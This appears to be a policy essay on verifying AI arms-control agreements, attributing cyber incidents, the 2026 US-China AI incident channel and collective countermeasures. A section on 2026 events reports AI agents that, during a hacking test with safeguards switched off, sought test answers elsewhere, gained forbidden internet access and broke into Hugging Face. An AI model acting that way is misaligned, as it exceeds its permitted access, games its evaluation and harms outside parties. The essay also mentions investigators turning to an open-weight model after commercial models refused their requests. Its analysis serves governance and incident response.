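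Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. Nearly all the disputed sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces or belonged to the security office that protected him and had hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly used inspections to contact plotters. He therefore had a strong reason to keep inspectors out even though he had no weapons to hide. The United States treated the obstruction as evidence of weapons and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think full inspections would have prevented the war. This is hard to know, because some American officials wanted Saddam gone in any case.

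Their other cases show how negotiators can avoid the problem. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because the ships took years to build in open yards, where spies could count them. Limits on aircraft failed because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, and only inspectors inside it could have noticed. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because its ally France would have learned how few supplies Britain had. Satellites later allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to count each other's missile silos without inspections, which made their first limits on strategic weapons possible.

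The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered smaller, mobile missiles that satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" but then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories on those terms. It later asked for access to only one production site, where a sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken the country.

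A neutral monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. But both sides would have to trust the monitor, and Iraq's experience shows how easily an intelligence service can exploit an international body's inspectors.

### What inspectors counted and what they missed

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, finds that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. The table compares one such agreement with three that had inspectors.

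| Agreement | What inspectors check | Who inspects | What they missed or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Declared uranium and plutonium | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Secret work in Iran before 2002; Iran's enriched uranium since 2025 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared weapons, their destruction, and chemical plants | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Weapons that Syria kept and used |
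| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Nobody | A large Soviet weapons programme |
| US-Russian START treaties | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Officials of the two countries | No large hidden force came to light, but Russia ended the inspections |

Most non-nuclear states accept IAEA safeguards as part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which they give up nuclear weapons and are promised access to civilian nuclear technology. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its inspectors compare a plant's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements. If a state diverts a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, the IAEA aims to detect it within one month (IAEA, 2025).

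This accounting is much better at tracking declared material than at finding hidden sites. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors confirmed breaches only afterwards (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Accounting also stops when a government refuses inspectors access. Iran has kept them out of its bombed nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States attacked those sites in June 2025. The IAEA report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that just before the attack Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and roughly ten significant quantities. A year later the agency could not say where any of it was. Of the 22 facilities Iran had declared, inspectors reached only those at the Bushehr power station during the months the report covers.

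Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. In November 2026 four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026). Iran had told the agency that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". A country whose nuclear sites have just been bombed might hide its remaining material to protect it from another attack or to build a bomb, and inspectors can't tell which from outside.

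The chemical weapons inspectorate has only about 100 inspectors, according to an essay from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). Its main success is that by 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks under its supervision. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years, probably because the demand would amount to a public accusation. Wasil and colleagues report that the other members suspended some of Syria's rights because it had used chemical weapons and had not cooperated fully with inspectors.

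The biological convention has no inspectors for several reasons. One is that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how this mix of civilian and military uses affects the prospects for arms control. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022), governments also cared more about monitoring chemical weapons because they thought them more effective on the battlefield than biological ones. When negotiators later drafted inspection rules for the biological convention, the United States rejected them, partly to protect companies' trade secrets.

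The Soviet Union exploited the gap to build a large secret programme, which defectors exposed. Trager still thinks the ban was worthwhile, because hardly any country now admits to having biological weapons and scientists can't openly work on them. He concedes that nobody can know what would have happened without it.

The START treaties had the most intrusive inspections of the four. Under the first one, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors stayed at certain plants around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Its eventual successor, New START, relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads. The treaty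 expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Inspectors knew how to count warheads, but that could not save the treaty once the two governments had fallen out over the war in Ukraine.

Exiles or defectors exposed secret weapons programmes in Iran and the Soviet Union. In Iraq, Saddam's son-in-law fled and revealed much of the biological weapons programme. An agreement on AI would therefore need a safe way for engineers to report violations, including those by their own government. Reporting may be easier at an American company than at a Chinese one, so Washington would have reason to worry that it was revealing more than Beijing.

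### Checking large training runs

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and several weeks or months, so it is hard to hide. Daley works through a case in which the United States and China agree to announce every training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. The agreement would not limit how capable a model may become. It would only warn each side of what the other is building, which is less useful than a limit but easier to accept. It would work as follows:

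1. Each government passes a law that makes its companies declare a run above the threshold before starting it.
2. Chip owners report their stocks, so that monitors know roughly how much computing is available.
3. Data centres keep tamper-evident logs of how they use the chips.
4. A secretariat that both countries govern receives limited reports from these logs and compares them with the chip inventories and other evidence, such as power consumption.
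5. If the figures don't match, the secretariat asks for managed access, which is a visit under agreed rules that let the host shield unrelated secrets.

A company can make its log tamper-evident by giving each entry a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an old entry, none of the codes after it will match. The company sends the newest code to the secretariat every day, so it can't rewrite the whole log undetected either. This shows that nobody has altered the entries since, but not that they were true when written. Verifying that would require the chips themselves to record and sign what they did.

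Chip inventories are useful because a large computation takes either many chips or a long time. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 calculations, a figure that has appeared in American AI rules, and each chip manages 4 × 10^14 calculations per second in practice. About 8,000 chips could reach the threshold in a year, or about 32,000 in three months. A monitor can therefore tolerate small discrepancies as long as it detects the loss of thousands of chips. The IAEA similarly focuses on detecting the loss of enough uranium for a bomb rather than accounting for every gram. The number of chips that matters will fall as chips get faster. The secretariat would also have to notice the missing chips before a hidden run finished, since a finished model is easy to copy.

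The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe applies here too. A data centre may train a commercial model one week and do intelligence work the next, and a rival could learn even from routine figures on chip use how quickly a country can mobilise its computing. The monitors will also have AI to analyse the figures, and can store them until they have better AI. Daley fears a spiral in which one side restricts its data to prevent spying, the other becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the first grows more suspicious. He proposes designing each report so that it contains only the answer to the agreed question and the inspected country can check what data left the building, though he concedes that nobody yet knows whether this would work against a determined state. He also wants laboratories, chip makers and governments to test the methods together before negotiating positions harden,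 as seismologists did for the test ban over two decades.

A treaty between only the United States and China would also not cover chips in other countries. A Chinese or American company could rent computing in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, so the countries that host data centres would have to take part. That gives some middle powers more influence over this kind of agreement than they have over the companies that build frontier models.

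### Harms that computing limits would miss

None of this would have helped the small state with the scrambled hospital records if the culprit was a gang using an existing model. The model's training run might have been properly declared and finished a year earlier. Using a model takes far less computing than training it. Tests of Mythos Preview showed that a few thousand dollars can be enough to build a working exploit. A gang could earn back the cost of renting a small office's worth of computing many times over in ransom, and no chip inventory would show anything unusual.

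Open-weight models are even harder to monitor. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable computers can run the model. A treaty could require a warning before such a model is trained, but it could not recall the copies once the model is published. Trager makes the same point about autonomous weapons, whose software is easy to copy and spread, while the hardware takes more resources.

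Even for new models, a fixed threshold will gradually lose its value. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, developers could match a model that once crossed the threshold using one-eighth of the computing, and would not have to tell anyone. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run if they use more computing when they answer. A company might split a run across several countries, or use distillation, which takes less computing than building a strong model from scratch. Daley accepts most of these problems and calls training computation a useful warning sign for the near term, not a measure of what AI can do.

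These checks would also miss most accidents. Other governments would have learned from advance notice of training that OpenAI had powerful models coming, but not that some of them would escape and break into Hugging Face. To prevent accidents, monitors would have to look at how companies test and contain their models.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if few of the people or sites it examines are cheating. Suppose monitors check 2,000 computing sites for undeclared training runs, and 1% of them, or 20, are cheating. If the test catches 90% of cheating sites and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, it flags 18 cheating sites and 99 of the 1,980 honest sites. Only 18 of the 117 alarms, about 15%, are real.

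False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when fewer sites cheat. If only two of the 2,000 sites were cheating, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. Governments might then conclude that the monitors are incompetent, when in fact almost every site is complying. The test is more useful for reassuring governments that a site is complying. In the original example, a site that triggers no alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of cheating, compared with 1% before the test.

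A second test makes the alarms much more reliable. If monitors recheck the 117 flagged sites with a different, equally accurate method, they will on average confirm 16 cheats and wrongly confirm five honest sites, so about three-quarters of the remaining alarms are real. However, nearly four of the 20 cheats now escape detection, up from two. The improvement also depends on the two methods making different mistakes. If a power cut makes an honest site look suspicious both in its logs and on its electricity meter, the second test will not clear it.

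On-site inspections could serve as the second test, but governments would limit their number, as they did in 1963. If inspectors picked seven of the 117 flagged sites at random, they would find one violation on average. With three visits, they would find one about half the time. A small quota may be acceptable if monitors can first narrow the list of sites.

Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but note that frequent ones make a deal harder to sustain because a state might be punished despite complying. An alarm should therefore lead first to a question, and then to a visit if the answer is poor. If the first alarm triggered sanctions, more than four in five sanctions in this example would fall on honest sites, and their governments would soon question whether to stay in the agreement.

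### Can anyone verify software?

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and says countries compete over the chips, factories, energy and talent behind it.

Fujimoto and Benz, who favour arms control for military AI, describe why compliance is technically difficult to check. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, and experts on both sides could check the measurement against a known physical standard. No equivalent instrument exists for AI models. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside neural networks, but their methods can't yet give proof that all experts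 would accept. A model is also a file, which has no weight and can be copied without removing the original.

The critics are right that no inspector can certify a model as harmless, or prove that a country has no secret copy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also treats proving a negative as one of the main difficulties, but suggests that verification may be workable. An agreement can cover things around the software that people can observe, rather than the software itself.

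Hardware is the easiest of these to check. Chips come from a few factories, fill large buildings and use a lot of power. The National Institute for Public Policy's own list of what countries compete over includes several things that inspectors can count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) likewise focuses on AI development that needs thousands of chips. A monitor can learn from hardware who could train a large model, but very little about what someone will do with it.

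Monitors can also check a company's conduct, including whether it takes the precautions that the draft rule on AI agents would require. An inspector could ask a company to start a harmless agent on a sealed network, then ask it without warning in the middle of the night to shut the agent down. Inspectors could also run a standard set of hacking tests on a model, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, and record a digital fingerprint of the version they tested. If the company later ran a different version in its place, the fingerprint would not match. Hacking tests can show that a model is dangerous more reliably than they can show that it is safe, since the testers may have missed a dangerous ability. Other governments could still use these checks to learn whether a company was taking the precautions it had promised.

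Declarations are the weakest evidence on their own, because a government can lie in them. They are more useful when monitors compare them with one another. If a chip maker reports selling 50,000 chips to a country whose data centres declare 30,000, someone has to explain the other 20,000. The explanation may be innocent, such as chips still in storage, but a government that makes one up has to keep its later reports consistent with it. Iran's declaration of the Isfahan plant was useful but limited. The IAEA learned from it that the plant existed, but could learn little else about the plant for a year and a half.

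Inspectors could check almost nothing in advance to verify a promise not to launch cyberattacks on hospitals. Preparing an attack takes an ordinary computer, some rented servers, and either a few skilled people or a capable AI model. Intelligence services use the same tools for spying, which the promise would allow. Monitors can do little until somebody breaks in. The best evidence will then be on the hospital's own machines, but staff may already be wiping the disks to get the wards running again.

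## Establishing what caused an incident and warning others

Attribution means establishing who or what caused a cyber incident and who is responsible for it. At the small state's hospitals, someone should copy the disks before staff wipe them, because investigators will have little other evidence. Attribution can take months, but hospitals abroad that run the same software need a warning within hours. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

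### Machines, operators and those responsible

To attribute an intrusion, investigators try to identify the machines used, the people or AI system that operated them, and the state or company responsible for those operators.

Evidence about the machines includes server logs, network addresses, copies of the malicious code and records of who rented each server. The usual mistake is to assume that the attacker is where the traffic comes from. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, partly through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Some officials suspected the Iraqi government, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

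Investigators try to identify attackers from reused code, working hours, payments and slips such as logging in to a personal account. But hackers can copy one another's code or plant false clues. The malicious program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained clues pointing to North Korea. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, showed that someone had forged these clues, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers with the attack.

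An attacker's habits are weaker evidence of who they are when an AI agent carries out the attack, because thousands of customers may use the same model. The company that runs the model has much better evidence because it can look up the account, the instructions and the agent's actions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model against about thirty organisations. Anthropic said it had needed ten days to work out the extent of the operation. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no company would have had these records.

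To tie the operators to a government, investigators need evidence of orders, pay or supervision, which often comes from intercepted messages. Investigators make mistakes when they infer a government's guilt from the hackers' nationality or from who benefits. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for hackers' attacks if it instructed, directed or controlled the hackers. A government that only tolerates a gang is generally not responsible for the gang's attacks, though it may have broken another duty. Evidence of a company's responsibility is in contracts, test plans and records of who could have stopped the system.

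Doubts at each layer compound, so investigators can have fairly good evidence at every step and still be about as likely to be wrong as right. If they are 90% sure which servers the intruder used, 80% sure which group controlled those servers and 70% sure that a government directed the group, they are only about 50% sure of the whole chain (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7).

### How long governments took in 2017

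WannaCry, the program that disrupted English hospitals, began to spread on 12 May 2017. Three days later a Google researcher pointed out that an early version shared code with the tools of a North Korean group. By June the NSA had reportedly linked WannaCry to North Korean intelligence with moderate confidence, and in October a British minister blamed North Korea in a radio interview. The United States formally accused North Korea on 19 December, seven months after the attack.

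NotPetya, a more destructive program, followed on 27 June 2017 and spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within a week. The CIA reportedly reached the same conclusion in November. Britain and the United States publicly accused the Russian military on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. Russia denied the accusation.

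In both cases, someone had named the likely culprit within days. Much of the remaining delay probably went into checking the evidence, protecting secret sources and persuading allies to speak out together. Faster analysis would shorten only part of it.

Attacks have sped up far more than attribution has. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents carried out many thousands of actions in its systems over one weekend that July. By contrast, the US government took 221 days to publicly attribute the WannaCry attack. Defenders therefore have to block servers, shut off accounts and install patches before they know who is attacking. Penalties can wait longer, because punishing the wrong state is hard to undo.

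### Proposals for an international attribution body

Two bodies to investigate cyberattacks were proposed in 2017, but neither exists. Microsoft proposed an independent organisation of public and private experts, modelled on the IAEA, that would investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence. RAND's *Stateless Attribution* proposed leaving governments out altogether, so that nobody could accuse the investigators of working for one.

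Governments have several reasons to resist independent attribution. Their best evidence may come from spying, and publishing it can reveal how they got it. After the US blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, newspapers reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years. Governments also like to choose when to accuse. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to disclose the evidence behind an attribution. Some of the states with the most expertise run cyber operations that an independent body might expose. States that are often accused, such as Russia and China, would object that many of the private experts work for American firms.

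States can overcome this resistance, though slowly, as they did at the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24, against Russian opposition, to let it name those who had used such weapons. In their first report under this power, in April 2020, its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The report came much too late to help a victim, but it came from investigators authorised by a vote of the members rather than from one of Syria's enemies.

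A cyber body could start by publishing only what it learned about the machines and the code, and leave governments to judge who gave the orders. That would avoid most arguments over secret sources, because much of the evidence would come from the victim's own computers. It would also give members some agreed facts if they had to vote on whether a breach had occurred. Small states would benefit most, since they have no intelligence service that could check what a powerful ally tells them.

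### The intrusion that nobody ordered

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected the July 2026 intrusion itself. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By then it knew which of its systems the intruder had entered, but not which model was behind the AI agents involved or who was running them. It called the culprit an attacker and reported the case to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, described the intrusion as apparently one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent.

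The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents belonged to it. The company had switched off some of the usual safeguards to test the agents' hacking skills, and they had looked for the test answers elsewhere. An alarm on 19 July had prompted an investigation, and on 20 July staff linked the agents to the incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI described these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Nine days had passed since the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

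Nine days is very fast by the standards of 2017. It took so little time because OpenAI found the evidence in its own records and decided to publish. Hugging Face's analysis was good, but it could not have identified OpenAI. A less candid company might have said nothing, and a victim in another country might have had no way to make it disclose what it knew.

If the agents had entered a Chinese state laboratory instead, Chinese investigators would have found stolen credentials and a skilled, persistent intruder. They could have suspected American intelligence for nine days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and they might then have taken the admission for a cover story. Outsiders checked parts of OpenAI's account. CrowdStrike helped validate what the models had done, and two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report on why the models had done it. Even so,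 *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) identifies matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed. Beijing would also be unlikely to accept three American organisations as neutral.

A system built to name aggressors would handle such a case badly. If it could only find a state guilty or not guilty, it would have to either treat OpenAI's carelessness as an American attack or close the case because no state had attacked anyone. It needs a way to record that an incident was an accident, who could have prevented it, and whether those responsible stopped it as soon as they knew. It also needs a way to record that the cause is still unknown, which was the only correct finding on 16 July.

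Air accident investigations are a better model for this. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, their sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The country where the crash happened normally leads, the country that built the aircraft may take part, and investigators are supposed to send a preliminary report within 30 days. OpenAI published its full technical report 36 days after admitting its involvement, though no such rule required it to. But a company that investigates itself decides what to leave out, whereas an accident investigator would have had access to the records from the start.

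Those records included early signs. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what it meant, and the tests resumed.

Investigators also need tools that work in an emergency. When Hugging Face sent the intruder's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. An attribution body would have to arrange access to suitable models in advance.

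### When to warn, and what the receiver should do

A government needs much less certainty to warn others than to accuse someone. Suppose a prompt warning prevents 9 units of damage if the danger is real and wastes 1 unit of effort if it is not. Warning then makes sense if the danger is more than 10% likely. If a correct accusation gains 1 unit and a false one does 9 units of harm, a government should accuse only when it is more than 90% sure. The numbers are invented, but they show why a government that waits to identify the culprit before warning others will usually warn them too late.

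**What sets off an alert.** In the July case, three possible triggers would have applied on very different dates. If a company had to report any agent that reached the internet against its rules, OpenAI would have reported in late May. If it had to report only confirmed damage to outsiders, it would have reported on 20 July. An intermediate trigger, such as an agent breaking into any system outside the company, would have applied from about 9 July, although nobody at OpenAI knew of the break-ins then. The broadest trigger gives the most time but would produce many alerts about trivial lapses. One solution is for companies to report lapses to their own government, and for governments to alert one another only when an agent may have got into foreign systems or when they can't stop it.

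The AI company will usually know about an incident first, so it should warn the victim and its own government at the same time, and the government should then alert other countries. Victims must also be able to raise the alarm, because they sometimes find out first, as Hugging Face did when it discovered the intrusion days before OpenAI. A state that has caused an accident has a reason to keep quiet. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. A runaway AI agent produces nothing that every neighbouring country can measure, so a government might be able to hide an incident for longer.

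The first warning should go out within hours and contain only what others need to protect themselves: which products are at risk, what signs to look for, whether the system has been stopped, and whom to call. Details can follow. A rival that receives an alert about an unpatched flaw could use the flaw before the victims fix it, so the sender should describe protective steps and leave out the exploit.

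The receiver of a warning should confirm receipt, pass it to the people who run the affected systems, preserve its own logs, and report back if it finds the same intruder. It should not treat warnings as admissions of guilt, or other governments will learn not to send them. In 2021, UN experts applied a similar principle to replies.

### The US-China incident channel

The idea for the channel came from Washington. On 20 September 2026, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, on the earlier summit in May, includes one contributor's view that Beijing had a "real incentive" to support a protocol covering cyberattack escalation and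 crisis communication.

Both governments published the outcome on 26 September in almost the same words. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI. It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two items but calls the technology AI, although Washington had said both sides would use the new term. It adds that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

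Neither text explains how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. A week later, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026), Bessent still described the notification process as something he would propose, and he assumed Beijing would agree. He linked the idea to what he called China's sudden epiphany about the risks of its open-source AI. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

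Washington has also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This leaves room for a hotline between the two governments, but much less for an independent body to investigate what they tell each other.

The first test was the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Beijing had promised a further exchange on AI "in November", and Washington had promised one "by November". On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

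Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more specific agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Only the American side described it that way. Xinhua did not mention a military agreement, and neither account mentions the incident channel. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes that disputes over chips and export controls continued. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

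### Earlier hotlines

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 convinced Washington and Moscow that they needed a faster link. One of Khrushchev's messages had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The hotline that opened in August 1963 used teleprinters rather than telephones so that each side could read and translate the words carefully. Its best-known early use came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading there were going to help it.

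The 1963 agreement set up a line but did not require the two governments to use it. They added that duty in 1971, when they promised to notify each other of unexplained nuclear incidents. The table compares that promise with the convention on nuclear accidents that governments adopted five months after Chernobyl, and with what the United States and China had made public about their channel by mid-November 2026.

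| | US-Soviet agreement, 1971 | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | US-China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war | An accident that may spread harmful radiation across a border | "AI incidents", without a definition |
| Sender | Either government | The state where the accident happened | Either government |
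| Speed | Immediately | At once | "Prompt", in Bessent's description |
| What follows | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless | The sender supplies more details and answers questions | Nothing published |

The American and Chinese militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but it has failed when relations were bad. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. China tends to treat such contacts as a reward for good relations and to withhold them when relations are worst, which is when the United States most wants them.

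Cyber contacts have followed the same pattern. China suspended a joint working group in May 2014 after the United States charged five Chinese military officers. The September 2015 pledge on commercial theft came with a new hotline and regular talks between ministers, but the talks lapsed after 2017.

An AI channel could avoid some of this if technical staff ran it around the clock and exchanged test messages every day, as operators did on the 1963 line. A duty officer can acknowledge an alert about a runaway agent without asking a minister whether political relations allow a reply. The two governments could also agree now not to suspend the channel during a dispute, though China's record with military lines suggests such a promise might not last.

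Even a reliable channel between the United States and China would connect only those two governments. Neither has promised to pass warnings on to other countries, so a small state might not learn of a runaway American or Chinese AI agent until its hospitals stopped working. The two governments could reduce that risk by sending a shorter version of each alert to the offices in the UN's directory of contact points.

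## Responding together to an attack or a breach

Once a warning has gone out, governments can also send technicians to help the victim, blame the culprit publicly, impose sanctions, take countermeasures or, in the gravest cases, use force. The legal threshold generally rises with each step, and governments disagree about whether an unharmed state may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Most practical experience with joint responses comes from NATO and the European Union, whose members largely agree on who their adversaries are.

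### What the law requires at each step

| Response | Example | Legal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help | Foreign specialists restore a hospital's records | The victim's consent |
| Public blame | A government names the unit behind an attack | None |
| Sanctions | A travel ban or asset freeze | Usually only a basis in the sanctioning state's own law |
| Countermeasures | Disabling the attacking state's servers | An unlawful act by that state |
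| Force in self-defence | A strike on the attacker's command centre | An armed attack |

*Countermeasures of Others* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2024) points out that many economic sanctions and breaks in diplomatic relations are probably lawful without special justification. A government can expel diplomats, for example, without proving that their country broke the law. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion.

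*Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), a guide from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), sets out the stricter conditions for countermeasures. The victim may act only against the state that broke the law, and only to make it stop or repair the harm. The measure must be necessary, proportionate, temporary and reversible, and the victim must normally give notice first. If a foreign intelligence service scrambled the small state's hospital records, the small state could disable the servers involved but could not scramble the other country's hospital records in revenge.

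These conditions rule out countermeasures against a gang that works for itself. In a study of Russia's cyber proxies, Chatham House (2026) finds that even when a gang helps a government, the link is rarely strong enough to make the state legally responsible. Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* reports that no state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure, though some may have carried one out in secret.

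To decide whether a cyberattack justifies self-defence, most governments compare its effects with those of conventional weapons. A cyberattack that blew up a chemical plant would probably count as an armed attack. One that scrambled hospital records probably would not unless patients died as a result, and even then governments would argue about how directly the attack caused the deaths.

### Whether an uninjured state may join in

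A small state might have the right to take countermeasures but nobody able to carry them out. In May 2019, Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, proposed that states not directly injured may apply countermeasures to support the injured state. Schmitt (2019), in *Estonia Speaks Out on Key Rules for Cyberspace*, considered this the most noteworthy part of her speech. That September, the French armed forces ministry took the opposite view, writing that "Collective counter-measures are not authorised" (quoted in Schmitt and Watts, 2021, *Collective Cyber Countermeasures*).

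Delerue thinks the two positions were closer than they look, because Kaljulaid was asking for the law to change while France was describing it as it stood. In 2021 Estonia went further and listed countermeasures among the steps that states may already take collectively. France again rejected collective countermeasures the same year.

By June 2025, 33 states had published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations. Eleven had commented on countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured, and six clearly supported some form of them, though on different grounds. Estonia would let such a state act because the victim asks for help. Poland, Austria and Colombia would let it act because the responsible state has broken a duty owed to the international community as a whole, such as the ban on aggression. Ireland and Costa Rica seem to accept both grounds. New Zealand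 is open to helping on request, while Canada sees too little state practice to call such countermeasures lawful. Opinion has therefore moved towards Estonia's view that they can be lawful, but only among a few states, and neither the United States nor China has taken a position. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) still describe opinion as divided.

Supporters of collective countermeasures argue that the present rule is unfair to states with few cyber specialists. They add that the law of self-defence lets allies use force to help the victim of an armed attack, so it seems odd that allies may not disable a server to help the victim of a lesser attack. Opponents fear that powerful states would use the right selectively. James Crawford, who led the UN's work on the law of state responsibility, wrote that collective countermeasures remain associated with "power politics and gunboat diplomacy".

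The main precedent favours opponents of collective countermeasures. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that Nicaragua's support for rebels in neighbouring countries could justify countermeasures only by those countries, not by the United States. But the American measures included force, and the neighbours had not asked for them. Crawford thought the court might have decided differently if the neighbours had asked.

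Canada offers a partial solution by accepting that other states may give an injured state technical and legal help, as long as the injured state alone decides how to respond. A collective security treaty could go further by making the ban on attacking hospitals a duty that each member owes to all the others. Every member would then have a legal interest in a breach, and the treaty could list the countermeasures that members agree in advance to accept. The treaty would not bind non-members, and France might still object to a broad version.

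### Albania and NATO's Article 5

NATO leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and the alliance reaffirmed this in February 2022, as ORF, an Indian research institute, notes. The allies decide case by case and have never published a threshold. This uncertainty may deter attackers, but it also means a victim can't be sure of help.

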